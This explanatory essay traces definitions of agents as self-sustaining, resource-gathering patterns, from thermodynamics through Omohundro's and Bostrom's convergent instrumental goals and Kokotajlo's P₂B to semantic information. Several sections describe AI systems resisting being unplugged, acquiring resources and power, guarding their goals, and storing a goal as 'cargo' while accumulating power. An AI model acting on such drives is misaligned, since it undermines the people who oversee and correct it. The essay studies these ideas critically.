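# Agents as self-sustaining patterns that gather resources

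## Entropy, free energy and the physical definition of life

In ordinary usage, an agent is something that acts to achieve a goal. Some writers on artificial intelligence, biology and physics instead define an agent as a pattern that takes in energy, data, money or power and uses them to sustain itself, grow and gather more. This idea has an older model in physics, where a living thing is a system that stays out of equilibrium by consuming free energy.

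### Equilibrium and entropy

A cup of hot tea in a closed room cools, and the room warms very slightly, until both are at the same temperature and nothing more happens. Physicists call this end state thermodynamic equilibrium. In *What is Life?* (1944), Erwin Schrödinger described how matter reaches this state when nothing outside disturbs it: friction stops its motions, differences of electrical and chemical potential even out, substances that can react do so, and heat conduction makes the temperature uniform. The last stage can be slow. If a glass of pure water stands beside a glass of sugar water in a sealed case, nothing seems to happen for a day or so, but the pure water is evaporating and condensing on the sugar solution, and will do so until the first glass is empty. So a thing can last a long time without doing anything to keep itself going, because it may just be running down slowly.

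Entropy is the quantity that rises as a system runs down. It has two definitions, which agree. In terms of heat, a body at absolute temperature $T$ that slowly and reversibly takes up a small amount of heat $dQ$ gains entropy $dQ/T$. Melting a kilogram of ice takes about 334 kilojoules at 273 kelvin (K), so the entropy of the water rises by about 1.2 kilojoules per kelvin. Dividing by temperature gives natural processes a direction. If 100 joules flow from a body at 400 K to a body at 300 K, the hot body loses 0.25 J/K and the cold body gains 0.33 J/K, so the total rises. Heat flowing the other way by itself would lower the total, which the second law of thermodynamics rules out. Under this law, the entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter, never decreases.

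The other definition is statistical. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula, in Schrödinger's notation, is

$$S = k \log D,$$

where $k$ is a constant of nature and $D$ measures what Schrödinger called atomic disorder. More exactly, $D$ counts the microscopic arrangements of the atoms that look the same from outside. Sugar molecules have vastly more ways to be spread through a whole glass of water than to sit together in a lump, which is why sugar spreads out and does not gather itself up again.

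### Why a steady state has to export entropy

Organisms are not isolated. They are open systems, which exchange both energy and matter with their surroundings, and the entropy of an open system can go down. To see how, split any change in its entropy into two parts:

$$dS = d_iS + d_eS, \qquad d_iS \ge 0.$$

The first part, $d_iS$, is the entropy that irreversible processes such as friction, heat conduction and chemical reactions create inside the system. By the second law, it is never negative. The second part, $d_eS$, is the net entropy that crosses the boundary with heat and matter, and it can have either sign.

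Now suppose the system is in a steady state, meaning that its overall properties stay constant while energy and matter pass through it. Then $dS = 0$, and so

$$d_eS = -\,d_iS \le 0.$$

A system that stays in a steady state while irreversible processes run inside it must export entropy at the same rate it produces it. If it exports entropy more slowly, its entropy rises and it leaves the steady state. This is consistent with the second law because the surroundings gain at least as much entropy as the system exports.

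For a person the numbers are easy to work out. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts of heat, or 2,000 kilocalories a day, by the estimate in the University of British Columbia's *Heat balance in the human body*. Body temperature is 37 °C, or 310 K, so the rate of entropy export is

$$\frac{100\ \text{W}}{310\ \text{K}} \approx 0.32\ \text{W/K}.$$

Over a day that comes to about 28 kilojoules per kelvin, roughly the entropy that 23 kilograms of ice gain in melting. (Using the temperature of the skin, about 33 °C, barely changes the answer.)

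A living body is only approximately in a steady state, exporting entropy as fast as it produces it, and only over something like a day. *Continuous Monitoring of Entropy Production and Entropy Flow in Humans* (2023) reanalysed data on eleven middle-aged men who had rested and cycled in a chamber at 35 °C. It calculated entropy production from the oxygen the men used and the carbon dioxide they breathed out, and entropy export from the heat that the air carried out of the chamber. At rest the men produced about 0.18 W/K per square metre of body surface, or 0.36 W/K each for an average surface of 2.0 square metres. When they started to pedal, production jumped at once but export rose much more slowly, so for a while $dS$ was positive and their bodies stored entropy along with heat. An hour after the last bout the two rates roughly balanced again, but the men still held some of the stored entropy.

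The Ottawa researchers concede that for a warm-blooded animal this analysis differs little from ordinary heat accounting, because body temperature hardly varies. A 100-watt heating pad at 310 K exports entropy at the same rate as the person lying on it. Every steady state with internal friction or chemistry must export entropy, so the figure of 0.32 W/K is not specific to life.

### Free energy

What does a system have to take in, if it is to keep this up? Energy is not quite the right answer, because energy is conserved: over a day, an adult of constant weight gives off as much as he or she takes in. What gets used up is free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work. The air in a lukewarm room contains a great deal of energy and can't drive anything, while a small charged battery can drive a motor. At a fixed temperature $T$ the free energy of a system is

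$$F = U - TS,$$

where $U$ is its total internal energy. (Biologists mostly use a version suited to constant pressure, the Gibbs free energy, but the reasoning is the same.)

The link with the entropy balance takes only a few steps. Suppose a system at temperature $T$, in surroundings at the same temperature, takes in heat $dQ$ and receives work $dW$. Its energy changes by $dU = dQ + dW$. The heat brings in entropy $d_eS = dQ/T$. Put both into $dF = dU - T\,dS$, and the heat terms cancel:

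$$dF = dW - T\,d_iS.$$

A system that receives no work from outside loses free energy at the temperature $T$ times the rate at which it produces entropy. To stay as it is, it must take in free energy at the same rate, so "consuming free energy" and "exporting entropy" are two descriptions of the same process. A resting adult at 310 K produces entropy at 0.32 W/K and therefore needs about 100 watts of free energy, which arrives as food and oxygen instead of as work.

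### Schrödinger's negative entropy

The physicist Erwin Schrödinger asked what in food keeps an organism from decaying to equilibrium. He ruled out the exchange of material or energy, since one atom of nitrogen is as good as another, and so is one unit of energy. He concluded that "what an organism feeds upon is negative entropy". Boltzmann's formula with the sign reversed is $-S = k \log(1/D)$, where $D$ measures disorder, so negative entropy is a measure of order. An organism stays orderly by drawing order from its surroundings. Animals get it from the complicated compounds in their food, and plants get it mainly from sunlight. In terms of the entropy balance, this means $d_eS$ has to be negative.

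Other physicists objected, and he answered them in a note to the chapter. He said, in part, that he would have talked about free energy if he had been writing only for physicists, but he feared that lay readers would take the term as just another name for energy.

The other part is a real correction. The physicist Francis Simon had pointed out that the argument did not explain why people eat organic compounds rather than charcoal or diamond pulp. Schrödinger replied that coal, together with the oxygen needed to burn it, is also highly ordered in the physicist's sense. But he granted that the energy content of food does matter, and he took back the joke about the menus. An organism gets rid of its surplus entropy largely by giving off heat, and it has to replace the energy this carries away. Free energy accounts for both needs in one quantity, which seems to me the better reason for preferring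 it.

Simon's charcoal example also shows that whether something is a supply depends on the machinery of the system that would use it, though neither man developed this point. Charcoal and oxygen hold plenty of free energy, but a human body can use none of it because it lacks the chemistry to burn charcoal at 37 °C.

### Dissipative structures

Schrödinger asked how an organism maintains its existing order, while the chemist Ilya Prigogine asked how order could arise in matter that has energy flowing through it. Prigogine used the term "dissipative structures" for ordered patterns that exist only while energy or matter flows through them. He won the 1977 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and the citation on the Nobel Prize's page *Ilya Prigogine* specifically mentions this theory.

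The standard example is the convection cell. When a shallow layer of liquid is heated gently from below, the liquid stays still at first and heat passes up through it by conduction. A blob of liquid that drifts upwards is warmer and lighter than its surroundings, so it tends to keep rising, but viscosity slows it and it loses its extra heat before it gets far. Above a certain temperature difference, buoyancy is strong enough to overcome both effects. Warm liquid then rises in some places and cool liquid sinks in others, and the layer organises itself into a regular pattern of rolls or hexagons, each made of an enormous number of molecules moving together. The pattern disappears when the heating stops.

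A crystal is also ordered, but it can remain a crystal in a sealed box at equilibrium. The convection cell lasts only while heat flows through it, and it produces entropy the whole time. Such patterns do not form close to equilibrium, because small disturbances die away there, but far from equilibrium a disturbance can grow until it reorganises the whole system. Organisms are dissipative structures in this sense, and so are many things that nobody thinks are alive.

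### Definitions of life

Under the thermodynamic definition, a system is alive if it is open, takes in free energy and exports the entropy it produces, and so stays far from equilibrium with its surroundings for much longer than it would take to run down without that supply. The definition does not require cells, carbon or genes, which is a large part of its appeal to people who want to extend it to other kinds of system.

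The physical definition of life has three main rivals. Under the metabolic definition, a living thing is a system of chemical reactions that turns matter and energy from outside into its own material and activity. Under the self-producing definition, it is a network of processes that makes its own components, including its boundary. The Darwinian definition, which the biochemist Gerald Joyce published in 1994 and NASA uses as a working definition, is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution".

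Biologists and philosophers have not settled on any of these definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* says there may be thousands of competing definitions and does not expect a consensus. Each tends to exclude something living or include something that isn't. The Darwinian definition may count viruses as alive and may exclude mules because they are sterile. A flame seems to satisfy the thermodynamic definition.

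### Resources and goals

An organism needs free energy in a form it can use. A system that makes plans can use many other resources as well. In AI safety research, an instrumental resource is something useful for almost any goal, such as energy, data, money or power. A convergent instrumental goal is a subgoal that helps with almost any final goal (one the system pursues for its own sake). The usual examples are staying in existence and acquiring resources.

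In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In a later blog post, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he sorted them into self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. It can't win games if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to stop people from doing so. More computing power would help it play, and money would buy chess books and tutors. Developing a faster search algorithm would use resources once but help for as long as the robot runs, and completely redesigning itself might help even more. The robot's goal doesn't mention survival or wealth,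 but it has reason to seek both if it always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, judged by its goal and weighted by their probability.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later drew up a similar list of subgoals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. He thought "drive" was an unhelpful word, since people have no drive to file tax returns even though filing them serves most of the goals a taxpayer is likely to have. His claim is also more hedged than Omohundro's. It covers a wide range of goals and situations, and it allows that a subgoal is sometimes not worth pursuing. Bostrom added that for software, which can copy itself or move to another machine, keeping the same goals may matter more than keeping the same body. If so, it is not obvious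 what has to persist for the agent to persist. He also counted space, time, matter and free energy among the basic resources that a mature technology could use for almost any purpose, so the AI and physical vocabularies overlap here.

Omohundro and Bostrom start with an agent's goals and argue that gathering resources follows from them. Later researchers have used theorems on power-seeking to try to settle whether it does. An account of agents as self-sustaining patterns starts with the gathering instead. On this account, an agent is anything that gathers resources in the right way and uses them to gather more.

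## Agents as chain reactions that gather data, money and power

In *P₂B* (2021), the AI researchers Ramana Kumar and Daniel Kokotajlo came to this account from planning, not physics. They wanted to know what agency is and why it is powerful, and began by reducing Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists of subgoals to a single one. Kokotajlo then based a definition of agents on that subgoal.

### Planning to plan better

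Kumar and Kokotajlo use "planning" to mean using a model of the world to predict the results of various courses of action, and then taking the actions with good predicted results. This includes carrying out the plan as well as drawing it up. It also includes following any set of rules of thumb that leads to roughly the same behaviour as such a calculation, so a system can count as a planner without calculating anything, at least in the environments where its rules work.

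The one subgoal, called P₂B for "Plan to P₂B Better", is to "make there be more and/or better planning towards your goal". A planner that can't reach its goal with any obvious action can leave the job to something better placed, usually itself a little later. For example, someone walking through a building glances up from their phone to find the door handle. A moment later they know where it is and can plan their hand movement better.

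A planner can follow the maxim in several ways. It can improve its planning by finding relevant data or running faster algorithms. It can get better options by moving somewhere useful or acquiring money and power. It can also ensure that more planners share its goal by keeping itself running, winning converts or building successors. Kumar and Kokotajlo sort each subgoal from the classic lists into one of these categories.

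| Classic subgoal | What it becomes under P₂B |
|---|---|
| Self-preservation | More planners: prevent the destruction of the existing one |
| Keeping one's goals unchanged | More planners: stop existing ones from drifting to other goals |
| Self-improvement, cognitive enhancement, efficiency, creativity | Better planners: improve the existing one |
| Resource acquisition | Better planners: make more effective actions available |
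| Better technology | Resource acquisition, self-improvement or both |
| Avoiding counterfeit success, where a system corrupts its own measure of how well it is doing | Close to keeping one's goals unchanged |

This table uses the word "better" broadly. A planner with more money doesn't think any better, but it counts as a better planner because it can do more. Kumar and Kokotajlo even count a direct step towards the goal as a way of giving a planner better options. They expected the complaint that this makes their claim true by definition, and they mostly accepted it. They replied that the claim was not important or interesting on its own, but that a unified frame would help with later questions about agency. If the claim is true by definition, P₂B can describe agents that seek resources, but it can't be evidence that agents will seek them.

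Kumar and Kokotajlo treat resources as a means to better planning. A commenter on the post argued that one could just as easily treat better planning as a means to resources, since it lets a system use things it couldn't use before. This seems right to me, and it means that planning and resources each make the other more valuable. Oil, for example, was not much use before people had worked out what to do with it.

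### The loop and the fire

*Agency* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a sequence of short posts, opens with P₂B and then defines agents as the chain reactions that occur when planners succeed at P₂B. Each chain reaction is a loop in which a sensor takes in data and a learner uses the data to improve a model of the world. A planner then compares possible actions in the model and picks one, partly for its effect on later planning. The action brings in new data, and perhaps money, tools or allies, which the next pass can use.

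A market trader might notice that umbrellas sell out whenever it rains. She starts to check the forecast, buys stock before a wet week, and ends the week with more cash and a better idea of what sells. She spends some of the cash on a second stall, which earns more cash and shows her what different customers buy. Her resources don't all grow on every pass, since her cash falls when she buys the umbrellas, but Kokotajlo doesn't require them to.

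Kokotajlo compares this with fire. Heat drives flammable gas out of wood, and the gas burns in oxygen, releasing enough heat to do the same to the wood next to it. A fire takes in heat, fuel and oxygen and gives out more heat, and it reaches more fuel and oxygen as it spreads. A convection cell, by contrast, doesn't spread to new sources of heat. Similarly to fire, an agent takes in planners with some amount of data, knowledge, power and money, and produces more and better planners with more of each.

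He contrasts fire with the reaction between baking soda and vinegar, which he describes as narrow and brittle. That is a poor choice because the fizzing doesn't set off more fizzing, so there is no chain reaction. Uranium, which he mentions elsewhere, is a better example. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons. The reaction continues at a steady rate if on average one of these splits another nucleus, grows if more than one does, and dies out if fewer than one does.

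The same test should apply to agents, so a loop sustains itself if each pass brings in at least as much as it uses up. But unlike neutrons, the trader's cash, stock, reputation and knowledge are different kinds of things, and Kokotajlo gives no common unit for adding them up. If a firm runs down its money to collect data, for example, his definition doesn't settle whether the loop is growing or dying out.

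Kokotajlo did not think the definition "fully captures our intuitive concept of agency". But he thought these loops were important and close enough to the ordinary idea, and said he would "appropriate the term until someone pushes back". At this stage he presumed that a loop had to involve some sort of planning to count as an agent, which would rule out an actual fire.

### Six levels, and a broader definition

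Later in the sequence Kokotajlo ranked the kinds of algorithm that can control a creature's behaviour:

1. Do what worked for your ancestors. The creature has senses and fixed responses, such as swimming towards warmth.
2. Do what worked for you. It has a memory and some signal of reward, and it learns to run from red things because running towards them went badly.
3. Do what worked for others like you. It can tell when its situation resembles one it has watched, and it copies whoever did well there.
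4. Do what worked when you imagined it. It has a model of the world good enough to predict the results of actions it has never seen anyone take, and it picks the best. This is planning.
5. Learn from experience how to think. Any planner has to settle how many actions to consider and for how long. At level 4 these settings stay fixed, and at level 5 the creature adjusts them to what has worked.
6. Learn how to think from other people and from imagination. It copies ways of thinking that served others well, or predicts which ones would serve it better.

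Each level takes more computation than the one before and works in a wider range of situations. A real creature moves between levels. People may have to think about brushing their teeth the first few times, but after that a simple routine takes over. Kokotajlo did not claim that level 6 was the highest possible or that this was the best way to divide the levels. When a commenter doubted that most people ever reach level 6, he agreed to split it, because learning to think from imagined experience is much harder than learning a method from a book.

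By the end of the sequence, Kokotajlo (2022) had changed his definition of an agent. In *Why agents are powerful*, he asked whether the loop needs a planner and answered "sorta". A level 3 imitator can behave remarkably like a planning loop as long as there are successes to copy, but it falls behind when there aren't. He could have kept the word "agent" for level 4 and above, but he thought it better to say that the key thing is the "self-sustaining chain reactions that feed off instrumental resources" and spread to acquire more. Planning loops are then a particularly powerful and widespread case, as burning wood is among chemical reactions.

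This version puts resource gathering first, as the commenter on P₂B had suggested was possible. Kokotajlo also makes a falsifiable claim, that resources accumulate around algorithms rather than by themselves, and accumulate faster around algorithms higher on the list. If so, planning explains why some loops get so big.

It fits awkwardly with P₂B, though, because P₂B counts a good enough bag of heuristics as a planner. A level 1 creature has such a bag in the habitat it evolved for, so it would be a planner too. The line between level 3 and level 4 would then depend on how a system works inside, not on what it does, and P₂B doesn't make that distinction.

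Kokotajlo called the theory "a beta version at best" and said he had offered analogies and intuitions but nothing like a proof or a decisive study. He later lowered the sequence's priority because others were writing good things along the same lines, including *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*.

### The goal as cargo

In this theory an agent spends most of its time gathering things that would help with almost any goal. What is its own goal doing meanwhile? Kokotajlo's answer is that it travels as cargo. To move goods from one place to another, one could build conveyor belts, vacuum pipes or a line of cranes. For most jobs it is better to build a vehicle, which has a compartment for the load and uses everything else to move the whole assembly, load included. The load matters at the start and at the end, and in between it is dead weight. (There are exceptions, such as a dirt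 bike, which relies on the rider's strength and balance.)

In the same way, Kokotajlo argues, the best strategy for a sufficiently difficult goal is to build a system that stores the goal somewhere safe and mostly ignores it while accumulating data, resources and power, and using them to accumulate more. When the system has enough, it "unloads" the goal and acts on it directly. He presents this as an empirical claim that could be false in some other possible world, just as conveyor belts could be cheaper than cars in one.

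The evidence is weaker than the analogy suggests. Kokotajlo had argued that someone at the dawn of the steam engine could have been more than 90% confident that self-propelled vehicles would be useful, if people could build them. A commenter replied that this is very hard to judge now that we know how cars turned out. Kokotajlo conceded that his argument would not persuade anyone who didn't share the intuition. He was also unsure whether evolved agents have a separate compartment for their goals. A chess program may keep its measure of a good position apart from the code that searches for moves, but nobody has found an animal with its goals stored in one place and the rest of the animal built to carry them.

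A commenter had raised another objection to P₂B that matters more here. The maxim refers to "your goal" as if every system had exactly one. If a system contains two parts that want different things, they would benefit from trading with each other, but it is unclear whose goal the trade serves. The reply was that a system with no goals has no convergent instrumental goals either, and that something playing the role of a goal is part of what makes a planner. This is a fair defence of P₂B, but it helps the broader definition less, because that definition no longer requires a planner.

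A vehicle can also drive empty. If the analogy holds, a system could gather resources with no further goal, or with gathering itself as the goal. Kumar and Kokotajlo expected something like this to be fairly common. Rules of thumb such as "acquire money" save a planner effort, and it can end up pursuing them for their own sake. They credit the AI researcher Richard Ngo with a related point about trained systems. If learning, surviving and gaining power help in most environments, they probably help in the training environment too, so training may instil them as final goals.

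### A better fire against a bigger one

Kokotajlo thinks that agents differ in how quickly and robustly they can accumulate resources that help them accumulate more, and that small differences in this will decide who wins in the long run. He compares them to fires. In his example, a city is burning down with ordinary fire when a wizard lights a small "Magefyre" in one corner. Magefyre is slightly better at being fire. It gives off more heat, its sparks fly farther, and it can ignite more things. He expects it to end up burning more of the city than the ordinary fire does.

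Suppose the newcomer grows at a continuous rate of 12% a week and its rival at 10%, and the newcomer starts at one-thousandth of the rival's size. It draws level when

$$e^{0.12t} = 1000\,e^{0.10t}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{\ln 1000}{0.12 - 0.10} \approx 345 \text{ weeks}.$$

That is about six and a half years, which seems to support Kokotajlo's claim, but in those 345 weeks the rival would itself grow by a factor of $e^{34.5}$, or about $10^{15}$. If it started with a million dollars, it would end with $10^{21}$ dollars, millions of times what the world economy produces in a year. Both would run out of resources to gather long before the newcomer caught up. The result is more believable with a bigger advantage. At 20% against 10%, the newcomer catches up after 69 weeks, when the rival has grown only a thousandfold.

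So the fuel has to come into it. Let $x$ and $y$ be the shares of all the fuel that the newcomer and the rival have taken so far, and let $f = 1 - x - y$ be the share still left. If both slow down in proportion as the fuel runs out, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.12\,x f, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = 0.10\,y f.$$

The shortage slows both fires equally, so whenever the rival has grown by some factor, the newcomer has grown by that factor to the power of 1.2. Suppose the rival begins with 1% of the fuel and the newcomer with a thousandth of that. The rival can grow at most a hundredfold before the fuel runs out. In that time the newcomer grows by a factor of $100^{1.2} \approx 251$ and reaches about 0.25% of the fuel. It ends up about 400 times smaller than the rival, even though its growth rate was higher throughout.

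The outcome changes again if fuel keeps arriving and each fire has to burn some to stay alight. Suppose this upkeep uses 5% a week. The rival grows until fuel is so scarce that its weekly gain has dropped from 10% to 5%, which just covers its upkeep, and then it levels off. The newcomer still gains 6% at that point, so it grows by 1% a week. If it starts at a thousandth of the rival's size, it takes roughly 700 weeks to draw level. It keeps making fuel scarcer after that, so the rival can no longer cover its upkeep and the newcomer eventually has all the fuel.

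Kokotajlo allows for exceptions. The city might burn down before the Magefyre gets going, or ordinary fire might surround it and use up the fuel nearby. These outcomes are to be expected when the advantage is small and the fuel doesn't come back. His other example is the Omicron strain of COVID, which quickly overtook Delta from a tiny start. Omicron had a large advantage, and it could infect many people who had already had Delta, so Delta had not used up Omicron's fuel.

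Money, data and power behave like different kinds of fuel. Income arrives every year, a system can copy data without using it up, and one party often gains power over other people by taking it from another party. All of these calculations also assume that the rival doesn't react, but a large incumbent that notices a faster newcomer may imitate it, buy it or destroy it.

Kokotajlo thinks of an agent's overall growth as an aggregate of many abilities, so an agent can be ahead overall even if it is poor at some of them. His example is an AI system that needs a hundred times as much computation and experience as a human brain and can't process images, but runs as 100,000 copies that share what they learn. In a separate claim about firms and software, he forecast that such systems will outcompete people who use AI as a tool.

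### Ants and other cooperators

In October 2022, a reply on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this debate, argued that success depends on cooperation at least as much as on planning. It used biomass as a measure of power because organisms have competed for carbon atoms for billions of years. It estimated that bacteria, plants and fungi make up more than 99% of all biomass, though they plan very little. Among animals, after a rough adjustment for size and speed, it ranked humans and social insects, such as ants and termites, as the most successful. Humans make up about half of all large-animal biomass, and social insects make up most insect biomass despite being only 2% of insect species. Ants can't plan, and they learn very little from experience, but like people they can work together in thousands or millions.

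Evolution may have favoured this because planning is like the bicycle, which is far more efficient than legs but out of reach for a process that can only make small changes. Or a creature with an extra watt of power may gain more by using it to communicate with others than to think harder. In that case, planners may stay uncompetitive for as long as moving information around takes a lot of resources. AI also gave the reply some support in 2022, when the most promising systems were language models, which learn from human culture, and the more agent-like method of reinforcement learning had lost ground. That contrast has not lasted, because developers now run language models as agents.

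Some commenters doubted that cooperation and power-seeking are opposites. They argued that cells, tribes and colonies cooperate inside a boundary while competing fiercely with whatever is outside it, so a group whose members are good to each other can be very dangerous to everyone else. One commenter asked for a definition of cooperation, since a hammer could be called very cooperative even when someone uses it to crack a skull. The answer was that cooperators look for interactions in which both sides gain, while power-seekers try to win conflicts in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Symbiosis between species shows that mutually beneficial interactions can cross group boundaries.

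I think this is a good objection to the claim that resources build up faster around cleverer algorithms. Grass is at level 1 and there is a great deal of it. Adjusting for size and speed helps the case for animals, but the adjustment needs to be justified, and the reply made it only very roughly. The objection is much weaker against the broader definition. An ant colony takes in food, turns it into ants and sends them out for more food, so it is a self-sustaining loop whether or not any ant has a plan. By that definition, the cooperators together count as an agent, the colony.

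### Models of agents that leave out energy

Kokotajlo's lists of resources usually include data, money and power, but rarely energy. In *Rationalists are missing a core piece for agent-like structure*, the pseudonymous writer tailcalled (2024) argued that the whole LessWrong community neglects energy when thinking about agents. The usual picture leaves out an agent's need for energy and treats the agent as a region of the world behind a Markov blanket, a boundary that carries all the influence between inside and outside. Information comes in through the boundary, the agent updates its beliefs and picks the action that looks best, and information goes out.

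Muscles apply force and food supplies energy, so the channels between a person and the world carry more than information. tailcalled suggests that people tend not to mind when a model of an agent leaves this out, because they can always include energy in the laws of the outside world, and because they think of the brain as the agent and the body as a machine that it pilots.

Leaving this out also causes a practical problem. Suppose a system has to learn from video how some solid cubes move. A handful of numbers describe the motion, but the scratches on the cubes and the changing light on them may contain far more information. A system that tries to capture as much information as possible will therefore spend most of its effort on the scratches and light. If it modelled things in order of their energy, it would start with the cubes, because a scratch involves only a tiny fraction of a cube's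 mass. tailcalled admits that nobody has shown how to train a system this way, since a picture doesn't show how much energy the things in it have.

A commenter objected that agents have no use for most energy, such as the heat of the oceans, and instead look for free energy, which they learn to notice quickly. tailcalled answered that free energy is important but easy to get, since someone with a power socket and a cupboard full of snacks rarely runs short. tailcalled's complaint was that the standard mathematical models of agency don't include conservation of energy, not that people deny thermodynamics. The complaint was also that nothing like conservation of energy exists for politics, nutrition or programming, where tailcalled thinks the point still holds.

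The commenter has the stronger argument about the physics. tailcalled's example counts mass as energy, and a one-kilogram cube has about $9 \times 10^{16}$ joules of it, none of which helps whoever is pushing the cube. Energy measured this way shows how massive an object is but not whether it is a resource. Still, the main complaint holds, because a model in which acting uses no resources can't represent a system that has to gather them to keep going.

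In a follow-up, *the causal backbone conjecture* (2024), tailcalled turned from energy to limited resources in general: mass, energy, space, time and perhaps money. When causes push in opposite directions, the one with more resources behind it tends to win. A few entities have most of the influence, and occasionally the distribution shifts sharply and ruins whoever depended on the old one. An agent can't model everything, so it should at least model the largest flows of resources and whatever can redirect them. The learner in Kokotajlo's loop could use this to decide what to learn first. But tailcalled says the better-resourced cause wins "almost by definition", which opens the conjecture to the same complaint as P₂B. It needs a way to measure resources without looking at who won.

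### Reflexes, stores and spare room

*Consequentialists*, a post meant to explain the views of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, derives nearly the same definition directly from the physics of life. It generalises from organisms to any structure that steadily accumulates resources. An agent in this sense has an inventory for storing resources and a set of reflexes that together acquire them. The post also quotes Kokotajlo's broader definition for comparison.

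The reflexes have to be consistent with each other. An animal that puts food in its mouth and also spits out whatever is in its mouth will starve. If most of the pumps in a cell's membrane push an ion inwards and a few push it out, the few can undo much of what the others do. Evolution favours creatures whose reflexes work together, and so their skins come to separate the useful things inside from the harmful things outside. Unlike Kokotajlo's loops, the agent therefore has a boundary that an observer doesn't have to draw.

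This view also offers a way to tell agents from other objects by how they respond to resources. Goals alone can't separate them, because anything can be described as pursuing a goal. A rock, for instance, perfectly achieves the goal of doing exactly what that rock does. But almost any agent would have a use for a hundred-dollar bill, whereas a rock has no reflex that responds to one placed on it, and anyone can take the bill away again.

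One difficulty is that different agents find different things useful. *Consequentialists* answers that only some patterns bring control over many others. Someone who accumulates high-tech factories can reshape a lot of the world, unlike someone who accumulates unusual dance steps. One critic replied that this describes which structures gain influence but doesn't explain what kind of thinking gets them there. Another pointed out that top politicians have plenty of power but don't seem especially coherent in their beliefs or competent across many fields. The author granted that the model "takes a hit here" and suggested that business leaders fit it better.

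An inventory is useful only if there is room in it. The March 2026 post *Slack in Cells, Slack in Brains* reads P₂B as advice to leave parts of a plan open, since a planner will know more later and can make a better plan then. The planner needs slack to do this, meaning time or space that it has not yet committed to anything.

The biological case comes from a study of bacteria by Kempes and colleagues. DNA and membrane fill nearly all of a very small cell, while ribosomes (the machinery that makes proteins) and RNA fill nearly all of a very large one, because the need for them grows faster than the cell. The share of free volume is highest in between, at about the size of *E. coli* and many other well-studied species. This slack lets a cell add ribosomes when food is plentiful. It also lets the cell hold toxic waste for a while and remove it slowly, because the waste is more dilute in a larger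 space. The post conjectures that slack is a convergent goal for anything that reproduces robustly in a wide range of environments.

If that is true, the loop that lasts longest may not be the one that uses everything it gathers to gather more, and the growth rates in the Magefyre argument would be a poor guide to which agents survive a bad year. The evidence so far is slight. Biologists may have studied *E. coli* and its neighbours so well for reasons unrelated to free volume, and the post calls for a more systematic comparison.

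## Agents as systems that use information to keep existing

Kokotajlo's loops run on data as well as money and power, but he had no way to measure how much a given piece of data helps an agent to last. Kolchinsky and Wolpert proposed one in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018). Their "semantic information" is the information a system needs about its environment to keep existing. They suggested that the more semantic information a physical system has, the more it is an agent.

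Claude Shannon's information theory measures how strongly two things are correlated, whether or not the correlation is useful. A weathervane carries information about the wind but doesn't benefit from it. Economists identify useful information by giving the system a goal, such as profit, and counting the information that serves it. Some philosophers of biology look at what natural selection favoured. On this account, a small black spot in a frog's visual field means "fly" because frogs that snapped at such spots ate well. Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to avoid both approaches because a goal that a scientist assigns has meaning for the scientist, not for the system, and a protocell or a newly built robot has no evolutionary history.

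### What a remembered bit is worth

The calculation needs a division of the world into a system $X$ and an environment $Y$, a timescale $\tau$, and a probability for each combination of starting states. It also needs a viability function, which measures how far the system still exists at time $\tau$. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative Shannon entropy:

$$V = -S(X_\tau) = \sum_x p(x_\tau)\log_2 p(x_\tau).$$

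A system that is certain to be in one state has an entropy of 0 bits. One that is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 states has an entropy of 10 bits, so its viability is −10. Viability is defined as negative entropy because very few arrangements of a body's atoms are alive. By one estimate, an *E. coli* bacterium's atoms have about $2^{46{,}000{,}000}$ times as many possible arrangements as living ones. A system with high entropy is therefore almost certainly not in a living arrangement.

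The next step is a thought experiment that shuffles which system starts in which environment, while keeping the systems, environments and laws of motion the same. After the shuffling, the initial state of a system gives no information about the initial state of its environment, so $p(x_0, y_0)$ becomes $p(x_0)\,p(y_0)$. The original and shuffled versions both run forward to time $\tau$, and the value of the information is the viability lost through the shuffling.

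Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate this with birds that store food for the winter. To put numbers on it, suppose a bird remembers which of two equally likely sites holds its food, which is 1 bit of information. With its memory intact it finds the food and survives. Count every bird alive in spring as being in the same state, so the entropy is 0. If the memories are scrambled, half the birds go to the wrong site and starve, and a dead bird is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 states. The entropy is then

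$$S = 1 + 0.5 \times 10 = 6 \text{ bits}.$$

The first bit is the uncertainty about whether the bird is alive, and the rest comes from the half of cases where it is dead. Viability falls from 0 to −6, so one stored bit is worth six bits of viability.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this ratio of six to one the thermodynamic multiplier. At temperature $T$, acquiring a bit of information takes at least $kT \ln 2$ of work, and the same work could instead lower the system's entropy by one bit. A ratio above 1 means that a bit of information keeps the system's entropy down by more than that one bit. The ratio can be enormous. A system that has to guess which of two places holds a hamburger with a million joules of free energy misses 500,000 joules on average. At room temperature that is enough, in principle, to remove about $10^{26}$ bits of entropy. The value of information can also be negative,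 as in a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

### Separating useful bits from useless ones

The bird may also know a thousand things about the forest that make no difference to its survival. To find out which bits matter, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble only part of the information. They group the states of the environment with a function $\phi(y)$, so that the system can still tell the groups apart but not the states within a group. Different groupings preserve different amounts of information, $R$. The best viability for each amount gives the information/viability curve:

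$$D(R) = \max_\phi V(\hat p^{\,\phi}_{X_\tau}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I_\phi(X_0;Y_0) = R.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits of information that the system's state gives about the environment's state, and $\hat p^{\,\phi}$ is the distribution after the partial scrambling. The amount of semantic information is the smallest $R$ that leaves viability unchanged.

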